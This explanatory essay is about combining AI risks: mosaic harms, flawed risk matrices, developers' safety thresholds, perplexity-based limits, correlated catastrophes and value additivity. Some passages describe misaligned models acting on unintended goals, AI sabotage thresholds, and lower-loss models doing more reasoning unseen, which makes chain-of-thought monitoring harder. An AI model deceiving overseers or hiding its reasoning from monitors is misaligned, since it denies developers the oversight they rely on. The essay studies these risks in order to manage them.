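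A developer could limit these problems by borrowing from the safeguards on classifying compilations. It could define in advance the few combinations that would do severe harm, state the damage each would do, and monitor user histories only for those. For everything else, it could assess individual outputs and conversations. Such a list would miss combinations that nobody had thought of. But without one, a developer could use the mosaic argument to refuse almost any question, much as Marshall feared the CIA would use it to withhold almost any document.

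### What a combination adds to what people already have

The value of a piece of information also depends on what the user already knows. Suppose a model reveals one bit to three people. The bit is either one of two bits whose exclusive-or is a secret bit, or a copy of the secret bit itself.

| What the person already has | Gain from half of the pair | Gain from a copy of the secret |
|---|---|---|
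| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The other half of the pair | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The secret itself | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An evaluator who tested the half only on people with no background knowledge would therefore conclude that it was harmless, even though someone with the other half could use it to learn everything. Jones and colleagues point out that, at the opposite extreme, combining models gives no advantage to a person who could already produce the harmful result alone.

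Jones and colleagues cite earlier arguments that evaluators should look at a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. They think this could be large even for a perfectly aligned model. If every piece is already public, a model adds little risk by repeating one of them but may add a lot by showing which pieces belong together. Someone with one half of a pair and 1,000 public candidates for the other half learns nothing about the secret until they know which candidate is right. Identifying it takes about 10 bits, ten times as much information as the secret contains.

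The appeals court made a similar point about the tracked car. Each trip was visible to the public, but the chance that a stranger would observe all of them was essentially nil. The court also cited a Supreme Court ruling on FBI summaries of people's criminal records. Every event in a summary was public record, but the Supreme Court found that people had a separate privacy interest in the compilation. So "it's all public anyway" is a good argument only if people could realistically find and combine the pieces without the model.

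Controlled trials can measure how much a combination of harmless answers helps someone do harm. Suppose volunteers with a search engine try to find out which customers bought a certain drug, and 5% succeed. If either of two model answers alone leaves the rate at 5%, but both together raise it to 30%, the combination adds 25 percentage points. If 28% had succeeded with just the search engine, the combination would add only 2. Monitoring users for that combination might be worth some loss of privacy in the first case, but in the second it would burden many ordinary users and prevent very little harm.

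## How risk matrices and safety frameworks treat combined risks

A controlled trial gives evaluators percentages to compare, but for most risks nobody has run one. Organizations often use a risk matrix instead, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. They place each risk in a cell, whose color or number determines the risk's priority. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they promise or recommend stronger safeguards. With either tool, people usually judge risks one at a time.

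### Multiplying ranks

Many risk matrices number the likelihood and severity categories from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Wolters Kluwer, a professional publisher, criticizes an example in guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. A remote chance of a hazardous outcome scores 3 × 4 = 12 and an improbable chance of a major one scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the first appears twice as risky. But the numbers only show the order of the categories, so numbering the severity categories 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 would be just as valid and would change the scores to 30 and 6.

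Multiplying ranks can also reverse the order of two risks. Britain's National Risk Register uses five likelihood categories, each covering probabilities five times as high as the category below. Suppose a matrix uses a likelihood scale like this one, and each step in severity is also fivefold. The table compares three risks, giving the expected harm of each as a multiple of the expected harm of a risk in the lowest category on both scales.

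| Risk | Likelihood rank | Severity rank | Product of ranks | Relative expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 1 | 5 | 5 | 625 |
| Unlikely moderate accident | 2 | 3 | 6 | 125 |
| Possible moderate accident | 3 | 3 | 9 | 625 |

Multiplying the ranks gives the catastrophe the lowest score, though its expected harm is five times that of the unlikely accident and equal to that of the possible accident. Adding the ranks gives the right order, with 6 for the catastrophe and the possible accident and 5 for the unlikely accident, because each rank on this scale is a kind of logarithm. Multiplication tends to score risks in the middle of both scales above rare catastrophes, which are the main concern of AI safety frameworks.

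### Wide cells and reversed rankings

A matrix can mislead even if nobody multiplies anything. Suppose one cell covers a 5% to 25% chance of USD 1 million to USD 10 million in damage. Expected damage in that cell ranges from USD 50,000 to USD 2.5 million, a fiftyfold difference. A 24% chance of losing USD 9 million falls in this cell. A 26% chance of losing USD 1.1 million falls in the next likelihood category and gets a higher rating, even though its expected damage is less than a seventh as large.

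In the best-known critique of risk matrices, published in 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often less than 10%. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that errors become more frequent if likelihood falls as severity rises. A random ranking can then be better than the matrix.

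A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order when the more severe risks are less likely. Suppose a matrix has two rows and two columns, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the dividing line on each scale is at 0.5. Suppose also that the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is low on both and gets the lowest rating, but its expected harm (likelihood times severity) is 0.141. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is high on one scale and gets a medium rating, but its expected harm is only 0.065. In this example, every risk with the lowest rating has a higher expected harm than every risk with a medium rating. The matrix therefore orders all such pairs wrongly, while a coin toss would get about half of them right. Real risks don't follow this exact pattern, but minor accidents are usually more common than disasters.

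*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's practical cases, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranked two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

Cox also proposed that, at a minimum, every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. This standard is hard to meet for unlikely catastrophes. The lowest likelihood category usually starts at zero, so even its most severe cell includes risks with almost no expected harm. The designer can give that cell the top rating, in which case some trivial risks will get it too, or a lower one, in which case a 1% chance of a million deaths can't get the top rating even though its expected toll is 10,000 deaths.

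People also introduce errors when they fill in a matrix. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, describes a review of 30 papers that promoted matrices as a best practice. It lists centering bias, people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, among the known flaws. If people place most risks in the middle cells, the matrix distinguishes between even fewer risks.

### No cell for two risks together

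A risk matrix has no way to combine two entries. Suppose a disease outbreak and a ransomware attack on hospitals each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and each would cause USD 100 million in damage on its own. If both happen in the same year, the hospitals can't cope and the damage rises by another USD 1 billion.

If the outbreak and the attack are independent, they coincide in 1% of years, and the expected extra damage is USD 10 million a year. If criminals prefer to attack during outbreaks, the two events might coincide in 8% of years, and the expected extra damage would be USD 80 million a year, four times the USD 20 million expected from the two events separately. Both events stay in the same cells of the matrix either way, because each event's position depends only on its own likelihood and severity.

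An assessor can work around this by entering "outbreak and attack together" as a third risk, with its own likelihood and severity. This is sensible for a few combinations, but only if someone has already identified them.

Because the risks are not summed, the result also depends on how assessors divide up the list. If ten independent scams each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. An assessor who enters them as a single risk called "fraud" would put it in the 5% to 25% category above, while one who enters them separately would put all ten below that category. A department could therefore lower its ratings by splitting its risks into more entries.

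### The case for using a matrix anyway

In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) discuss the problem of negative correlation but grant that a matrix can promote discussion and help people tell high risks from low ones. If two engineers fill in a matrix and one calls a failure "likely" while the other calls it "remote", they can see that they disagree and examine the disagreement. Critics can prove that a ranking is wrong only by comparing it with the true probabilities and damages, and people who knew those wouldn't need a matrix. A well-designed matrix will still distinguish frequent, severe harms from rare, minor ones.

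This is a good reason to place risks on a grid, but not to multiply their ranks or allocate money based on small differences in score. The discussion would be just as useful without the scores. It would be more useful if participants also wrote down a probability range, since "unlikely" may mean 1% to one participant and 20% to another.

### From one rating for a model to separate thresholds

The earliest AI safety frameworks combined risks into one rating by taking the worst. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. A model could reach the third level either by making catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or by showing early signs of autonomy. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, gave each model an overall rating equal to its highest rating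 in any category. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall because it was borderline medium for persuasion, although low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. It would have had the same overall rating if it had been medium in all four.

Anthropic began to separate the risks in October 2024, when it started using safety levels to describe groups of safeguards instead of categories of model. This let it strengthen protection against one kind of misuse without reclassifying the whole model. Most developers with frameworks now use thresholds in some form. Nine of twelve published policies had capability thresholds, according to a METR catalog cited by Anterola and colleagues.

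The table compares three developers' frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | EU Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | None | None | None | Permitted as one format |
| Separate thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, tiers for each risk |
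| What the developer assesses | Risk left after safeguards | What the model can do | Additional expected harm | Probability and severity of harm |
| Rule for a model just below several thresholds | None | None | None | None |

The missing rule matters because tests are imprecise. Suppose a model scores just below four thresholds, but there is a 30% chance for each that it has actually crossed it. If the errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that the model has crossed at least one threshold. If the errors have a common cause, such as testers failing to bring out the model's full ability, the chance could be as low as 30%. A developer who assesses each threshold separately might never calculate the combined chance.

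A safety margin below each threshold helps, but developers don't know how wide to make it. Anthropic once aimed for a sixfold margin, measured in effective computing power. It dropped the figure in 2024, saying evaluation science was too immature to predict the precise margin needed.

### Anthropic's overall assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version Anthropic listed as of December 2, 2026, has four thresholds: helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, helping well-resourced teams develop new ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic postponed setting one in an earlier version and removed the category in version 3.0, though it still tests for cyberattack abilities.

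Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that analyzes each threat, gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has said these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy doesn't require a figure for the overall risk or give a formula for calculating one.

In its section on misalignment, where models act on goals their developers didn't intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses particular pathways separately and then gives an overall assessment. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also argues that the most serious hidden kind is very unlikely to exist, and that if it does, something is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

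These two claims about hidden misalignment describe successive conditions, so their probabilities multiply. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance of prevention, the chance of an unprevented catastrophe is 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 10%, it is 4%. Readers who accept the whole argument could still have estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of ten. Verbal ratings also give no way to calculate how many low risks combine into a high one.

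The policy does recognize one interaction between domains. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. Suppose a developer expects its models to reach a biological threshold in 18 months and needs 12 months to build the safeguards. If automation doubles the rate of progress, the models will reach the threshold in nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready. A biology test run today would give the same result with or without the automation.

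Anthropic recommends that any developer that reaches the research threshold should guard against misuse by its own staff and models and by every kind of user, including teams backed by leading states. This is a practical way to deal with an interaction whose size nobody can measure. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

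A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, and these multiply to an effective gain of ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

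### Abilities or expected harm

OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe similar dangers in ways that would combine differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws. DeepMind's threshold applies to a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching DeepMind's.

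Suppose a model raises the success rate of an attack from 10% to 20%, and each success does USD 1 million of damage. If criminals use it for 1,000 attempts a year, it adds USD 100 million of expected damage. If the developer lets only a few trusted companies use it and criminals manage ten attempts, it adds USD 1 million. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so both fall on the same side of a threshold based on ability, but the expected harm differs a hundredfold.

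The ability threshold is easier to test before release because nobody has to predict how many criminals will use the model. Expected harm, however, gives different domains a common unit, so a developer could estimate the additional harm from cyberattacks and from biological misuse and compare the total with a single limit. DeepMind's framework doesn't add harms across domains. If a model caused 60% of the harm that counts as severe in each of two domains, it would cross neither threshold, though the total would be 120%.

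OpenAI's framework also leaves out most harms that build up slowly. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Making hundreds of millions of people slightly less satisfied with their friends would probably not qualify. This condition keeps the framework focused on catastrophes, and OpenAI has other policies for everyday harms, but a model's staying below every threshold isn't evidence that its total harm is low.

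### The EU Code

Of the four documents, only the EU Code mentions matrices. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and they may present the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A matrix can pair words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Numerical ranges are less ambiguous than words, but they still put different risks in the same cell.

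Signatories must also define tiers for each systemic risk and decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. The Code lists compounding and cascading effects among the features that help identify a systemic risk, but it leaves developers to work out how to combine separate estimates into an overall judgment. One signatory could add up expected harms and another could take the worst tier, and both could say they had assessed the overall risk.

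This flexibility is reasonable while there is so little evidence, since a compulsory formula might be wrong. But regulators can't compare two developers' conclusions unless both explain how they combined the risks.

### What reviewers of the frameworks found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

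All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the largest probability and severity of harm they are willing to accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Without a tolerance, a developer would have nothing to compare the total risk with, so even a perfect rule for combining risks would be of little use. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They tend to test a fixed list of categories, so they could easily miss a danger that arises between two categories.

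The review combines its own criteria in a weighted sum. The best available scores in its four areas are 75% for governance, 54% for risk treatment, 47% for identifying risks and 39% for analyzing them. Their plain average is 54%, which suggests that the four areas count equally. If so, a company with perfect scores in three areas and no risk analysis would get 75%, more than double the highest actual score. But risk management generally needs all four areas, since good governance can't prevent a harm that nobody has analyzed. The scores for each area are therefore more informative than the totals.

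The reviewers assessed only what companies had written, not what they did. They finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% score applies to an older version. The new version might score higher or lower, because Anthropic added regular Risk Reports but changed its strictest standards from its own commitments into recommendations for the industry.

Anterola and colleagues try to replace this variety with common minimum thresholds. They conclude that developers could already agree on a threshold for serious cyberattacks, because OpenAI's "High" level and DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. OpenAI's "Critical" level has no counterpart at the other two companies. Anterola and colleagues would judge cyber risk by expected harm, but automated research by the rate of AI progress, because it has no single route to harm and could make many other risks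 worse.

Using two different units avoids claiming more than the evidence supports, but it leaves the most important interaction out of the calculation. The cyber total doesn't rise even if automated research is about to produce a much better hacking model.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the expected harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, lower for restricted access, and usually higher for releasing the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The simplest version applies one number to all pathways, although restricted access might stop most amateur phishing and hardly affect a state agency that can steal the model. A more general version gives each pathway its own number.

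### Can one number stand for many abilities?

In late 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether developers could use a single measure of capability to decide when to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

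According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

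Such a limit could cover a model that is strong in general but just below every specific threshold. It could also cover abilities that nobody has thought to test, which fixed lists of categories can miss.

Companies split text into tokens differently, which is one practical obstacle to a shared limit on loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. That is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves open problems. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but each company also tests on its own private code, so a shared limit would need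 a shared test.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, so a limit on loss would treat them as equals, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

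OpenAI's own figures show the same problem over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the loss may now be a better guide to progress than it was between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when it was a poor one.

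Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Rules that limit only one of several inputs often have this problem, because developers can increase the others.

Loss may still be the right measure for one danger. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Developers often monitor models by reading that reasoning, so lower loss makes models harder to supervise. This supports Pachocki's idea of tying the limit to better monitoring, even if loss is a poor summary of everything a model can do.

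Kaplan's preferred comparison, the capability index, is also a single number. Two models with a score of 140 could differ greatly in biology if the weaker one made up for it in programming. Using a better index instead of loss would reduce the problem that GPT-4o and o1 illustrate, but dangerous abilities would still need separate tests.

Pachocki proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which leaves open how to combine them. Suppose developers measure a model's progress toward two limits, one for loss and one for tested ability. A rule that stops a model when its average reaches 100% would allow one at 70% of one limit and 120% of the other. A rule that stops a model when it reaches either limit would allow one at 95% of both. Developers could catch both models by stopping at either limit or at an average of 90%. They would have to agree on that figure in advance, since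 a company whose model averaged 91% would have a strong reason to argue for a higher one.

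## Whether total risk is the sum of separate risks

Even if a model stays below every separate threshold, its developer has to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable together. The simplest method is to add their expected harms, as Anterola and colleagues do for cybercrime. Adding requires weaker assumptions than many people expect, but two sets of risks with the same total can differ greatly in how likely they are to cause a disaster.

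### Why expected harms add

Let X and Y be the harms that two pathways cause in a year. The year could turn out in many ways, and P(w) is the probability of outcome w. The expected total is

E[X + Y] = Σ P(w) × [X(w) + Y(w)]

= Σ P(w) × X(w) + Σ P(w) × Y(w) = E[X] + E[Y]

Adding the expected harms of separate risks does not require the risks to be independent. Suppose two frauds each have a 10% chance of costing USD 1 million. The expected total is USD 200,000 if the frauds are independent. It is also USD 200,000 if they always happen together, because there is then a 10% chance of losing USD 2 million.

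The proof requires that each harm be counted only once and measured in units that can be added. If a stolen password leads to a ransom payment, the ransom can be counted under phishing or under ransomware, but not both. Dollars can't be added to deaths without an exchange rate, and severity ratings from 1 to 5 can't be added at all.

Each estimate also has to allow for the other risks. Suppose a long power cut happens in one year in a hundred, and a hospital's computers have a 50% chance of failing in such a year and a 1% chance in any other year. Their overall chance of failing in a given year is 1.49%. An assessor who assumed normal power would estimate 1%, which is about a third too low.

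Risks can still be added when two events make each other worse, like the disease outbreak and the ransomware attack in the earlier example, as long as the sum includes the extra damage as a separate term.

### What the same total can conceal

Suppose ten disasters each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The expected number of disasters is 0.1 a year however they are related. The table compares three cases. In the middle case, a shared cause, such as the theft of a powerful model, occurs in 2% of years and gives each disaster a 50% chance of happening. In all other years, none can happen.

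| | Expected disasters | At least one | At least three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 9.6% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| Shared cause | 0.1 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.002% |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Correlation concentrates disasters in fewer years, so a year without any is more likely, but the bad years are much worse. If emergency services can handle two disasters at once but not three, they are overwhelmed about once in 9,000 years when the risks are independent and about once in 53 years when the risks share a cause.

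An insurer who wants to know the average yearly cost of claims needs only the expected total. To decide how much money to keep in reserve, the insurer also needs to know how likely the claims are to arrive together. A government planning hospital beds or backup power likewise needs to know how likely harms are to occur together.

### The USD 67.9 billion cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add USD 67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. The total covers ten pathways. One is phishing, where they assume that AI adds 16 million attempts a year, of which 12% succeed and cost USD 10,000 each. That comes to USD 19.2 billion.

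| Type of attack | Added damage per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-volume attacks, such as phishing and ransomware against small firms | USD 49.65 billion | 73% |
| Skilled attacks on large companies | USD 18.00 billion | 27% |
| Elite attacks, such as disabling critical infrastructure | USD 0.25 billion | 0.4% |

Like the baseline figures, these inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses. The baseline adds up to an outside estimate of USD 500 billion for all cybercrime (90% confidence interval USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion). Anterola and colleagues describe the dominance of high-volume attacks as a modelling choice, not a finding. Some of the guesses look too high. The no-AI baseline includes more than one attack a year that does USD 10 billion of damage. That is about the usual estimate for NotPetya, which is often called the costliest cyberattack in history.

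Anterola and colleagues compare their total with a USD 1 billion figure from SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. That law is concerned with a single incident that does more than USD 1 billion of damage, or that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Almost two million successful phishing attacks at USD 10,000 each would not meet this definition. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference point.

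Only two of the ten pathways have an average damage above USD 1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole nation. The estimate implies that AI would add one success of either kind about every 380 years. Their combined expected damage is about USD 10 million a year, or 0.01% of the total. The events that most clearly fit the law's definition therefore have almost no effect on the sum. (Attacks on software suppliers average USD 500 million, so some of those could also pass USD 1 billion, but an average can't show how many.)

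The total also depends only weakly on a model's most advanced abilities. According to the same calculation, a model that never completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack adds USD 49.9 billion a year. The figure rises to USD 55.9 billion for a model that completes it in 20% of runs and USD 67.9 billion for one that completes it in 60%, so tripling the completion rate raises the total by only about a fifth.

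Anterola and colleagues assume that defenders get no benefit from AI. If AI defenses prevented three-quarters of the added damage from high-volume attacks, the total would fall to USD 30.7 billion. The researchers are confident only that public access would add more than USD 1 billion a year. This conclusion holds across the whole range for the baseline, but it depends on the assumed number of extra attempts. With the lowest baseline and a twentieth of that number, the total would be about USD 0.7 billion.

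The calculation also treats the pathways as separate, although Anterola and colleagues note that stolen passwords can be used to launch ransomware attacks on large companies. The sum is still correct if each loss is counted only once, but the breakdown can mislead anyone who uses it to set priorities. Phishing accounts for USD 19.2 billion of the added damage and ransomware against large companies for USD 12 billion. If half of those ransomware attacks began with a phished password, stopping phishing could prevent up to USD 25.2 billion of damage. Anterola and colleagues suggest replacing the separate pathways with an attack tree, a diagram of how one event leads to another, and adding up harm only at the final outcomes.

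### Why AI risks may arrive together

Many AI risks have the same causes, which is one reason to expect them to be correlated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "risk amplifiers", such as competitive races, corporate indifference and coordination failures, which make every category of risk more likely and more severe. If a race leads a company to halve its testing time, its protections against cyberattacks, biological misuse and misaligned behavior could all weaken at once. Shared causes also make prevention more efficient. In the example of ten disasters, preventing the theft of the model would remove all ten risks, but nobody could tell this from a list of ten separate 1% chances.

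Another reason is that one failure can lead to others. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure can hold up emergency crews, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. A small fault in a service that many others rely on can therefore do more damage than a large fault in an isolated one. But they stress that failures do not always spread between connected systems, since backup suppliers, independent operators and emergency procedures can stop them.

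Safeguards can fail together too. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time. If half of each one's failures come from a single monitoring model that all three rely on, they fail together at least 5% of the time, or fifty times as often. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the number of protective layers is less informative than what those layers depend on.

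Faster AI research could raise several risks at once. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems speed up AI research. Anterola and colleagues expect faster progress to increase cyber risk, biological risk and the displacement of workers.

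Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress accelerates. If it does, a cyber disaster and a biological disaster each have a 4% chance of happening in a year. Otherwise, each has a 0.25% chance. The overall chance of each is 1%, but the chance of both in the same year is about 0.03%, three times what it would be if they were independent. An assessor who assumed that progress would continue at its current rate would also underestimate the expected total, because they would put each risk at 0.25%, a quarter of its true value.

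Some risks may instead make others less likely. A serious cyberattack could frighten governments into imposing controls that also prevent biological misuse. Nobody has measured how large any of these effects are for AI.

### What 272 experts judged

Experts could at least estimate how likely the risks are to occur together, but a recent survey comparing AI risks did not ask them to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study covered 24 AI risks, and each of the 272 participants rated only those in their areas of expertise. For each risk they rated, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years. The highest level, catastrophic, includes more than a million deaths or more than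 USD 100 billion in financial losses.

For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% if governments and companies took no further measures. Treating the 18 risks as independent would make the chance of at least one catastrophe 85% or more. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of reading because they did not assess the joint probability and think the outcomes are probably correlated.

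The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how the risks are correlated. For the five risks with the highest average severity, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralization, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. If the five overlap as much as possible, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.5%. If they are independent, it is 63%, and if no two ever happen together, it is 89.9%. The survey can't show which figure is closest to the truth.

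Adding the estimates would also count some harms twice. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both the dangerous capabilities and weapons categories. Competitive dynamics also overlaps with other categories. A race does much of its damage by leading companies to release unsafe systems, and that damage could also be counted under the risks those systems create.

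Two catastrophes on this scale may also involve very different amounts of harm. If a life is worth USD 10 million, a million deaths equal USD 10 trillion, a hundred times the USD 100 billion threshold for financial losses. The published scale also doesn't specify whether a loss must come from one event. At the rate in the cyber estimate, ordinary phishing, ransomware and other attacks would add USD 100 billion of damage in about 18 months without any large incident.

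The survey is still useful for its main purpose, comparing the risks with one another. Its probabilities may be too high because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. In a follow-up, researchers could ask the same experts how likely at least one catastrophe is, and how much the first would change the chance of a second.

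### Does badness itself add up?

Adding up the deaths or dollars lost in two disasters does not settle whether the two together are exactly as bad as the sum of how bad each is separately. Philosophers have debated a similar question about moral factors. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticized the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate contributions of its features.

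Kagan criticized the common practice of drawing moral conclusions from a matched pair of cases. The philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does it, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan replied that there may be another matched pair in which killing seems far worse, and the same reasoning would then show that killing is in itself worse. Kagan also asked why moral factors should add rather than, for example, multiply.

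Evaluators of AI systems can make the same mistake as Rachels. They might find that a chatbot's advice not to ask a pharmacist does no harm when the chatbot gives the correct dose, and conclude that the same advice is harmless when the dose is wrong.

Defenders of additivity reply that many apparent counterexamples leave something out or count something twice. Kant, for instance, thought it good for a virtuous person to be happy but bad for a vicious person to be happy, so the value of happiness seems to depend on what accompanies it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz answers that the difference is whether people get what they deserve, and that the values add again once desert is counted as one of the things that have value.

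Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, finds a flaw in the usual definition of additivity. If the value of "X and Y" is always the value of X plus the value of Y, then the value of "X and X" is twice the value of X. But "X and X" is just X, so everything would have a value of zero. Brown therefore defines the value of a whole as the value of X plus the value of the part that does not overlap with X. Under this definition, Kant's view is consistent with additivity.

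These replies succeed, but they make additivity much less useful for predicting harm. Evaluators can always make the sum come out right by adding an entry for the combination, as with the outbreak and the ransomware attack, but they can't work out that entry from harms they have measured separately. Kagan's argument is about what makes acts right or wrong, so it gives no reason to stop adding up expected deaths when an official wants to estimate deaths.

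### The last one percent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live for hundreds of millions of years.

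In a world of 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. If only these deaths count, going from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as going from the first war to the second. A defender of adding can reply that this count is incomplete. If a trillion people would have descended from the survivors, extinction also prevents those lives, and including them makes the second step worse than the first, as Parfit concluded.

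This reply depends on whether failing to bring people into existence is a loss, which philosophers dispute. Someone who thinks it isn't could still regard the last 80 million deaths as worse than any other 80 million, because they would end every culture and every unfinished human project. The sum would also have to include that loss.

Grey and Segerie make a similar distinction between catastrophic risks, from which humanity could recover, and existential risks, from which it could not. This distinction makes correlation between risks more important. Suppose humanity could recover from either of two disasters but not from both at once, and each has a 1% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. If half of each one's risk comes from a shared cause that produces both, the chance is at least 0.5%. Adding the two separate death tolls would give the same total in either case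 and would leave out the loss of humanity's future.

### One large accident or many small ones

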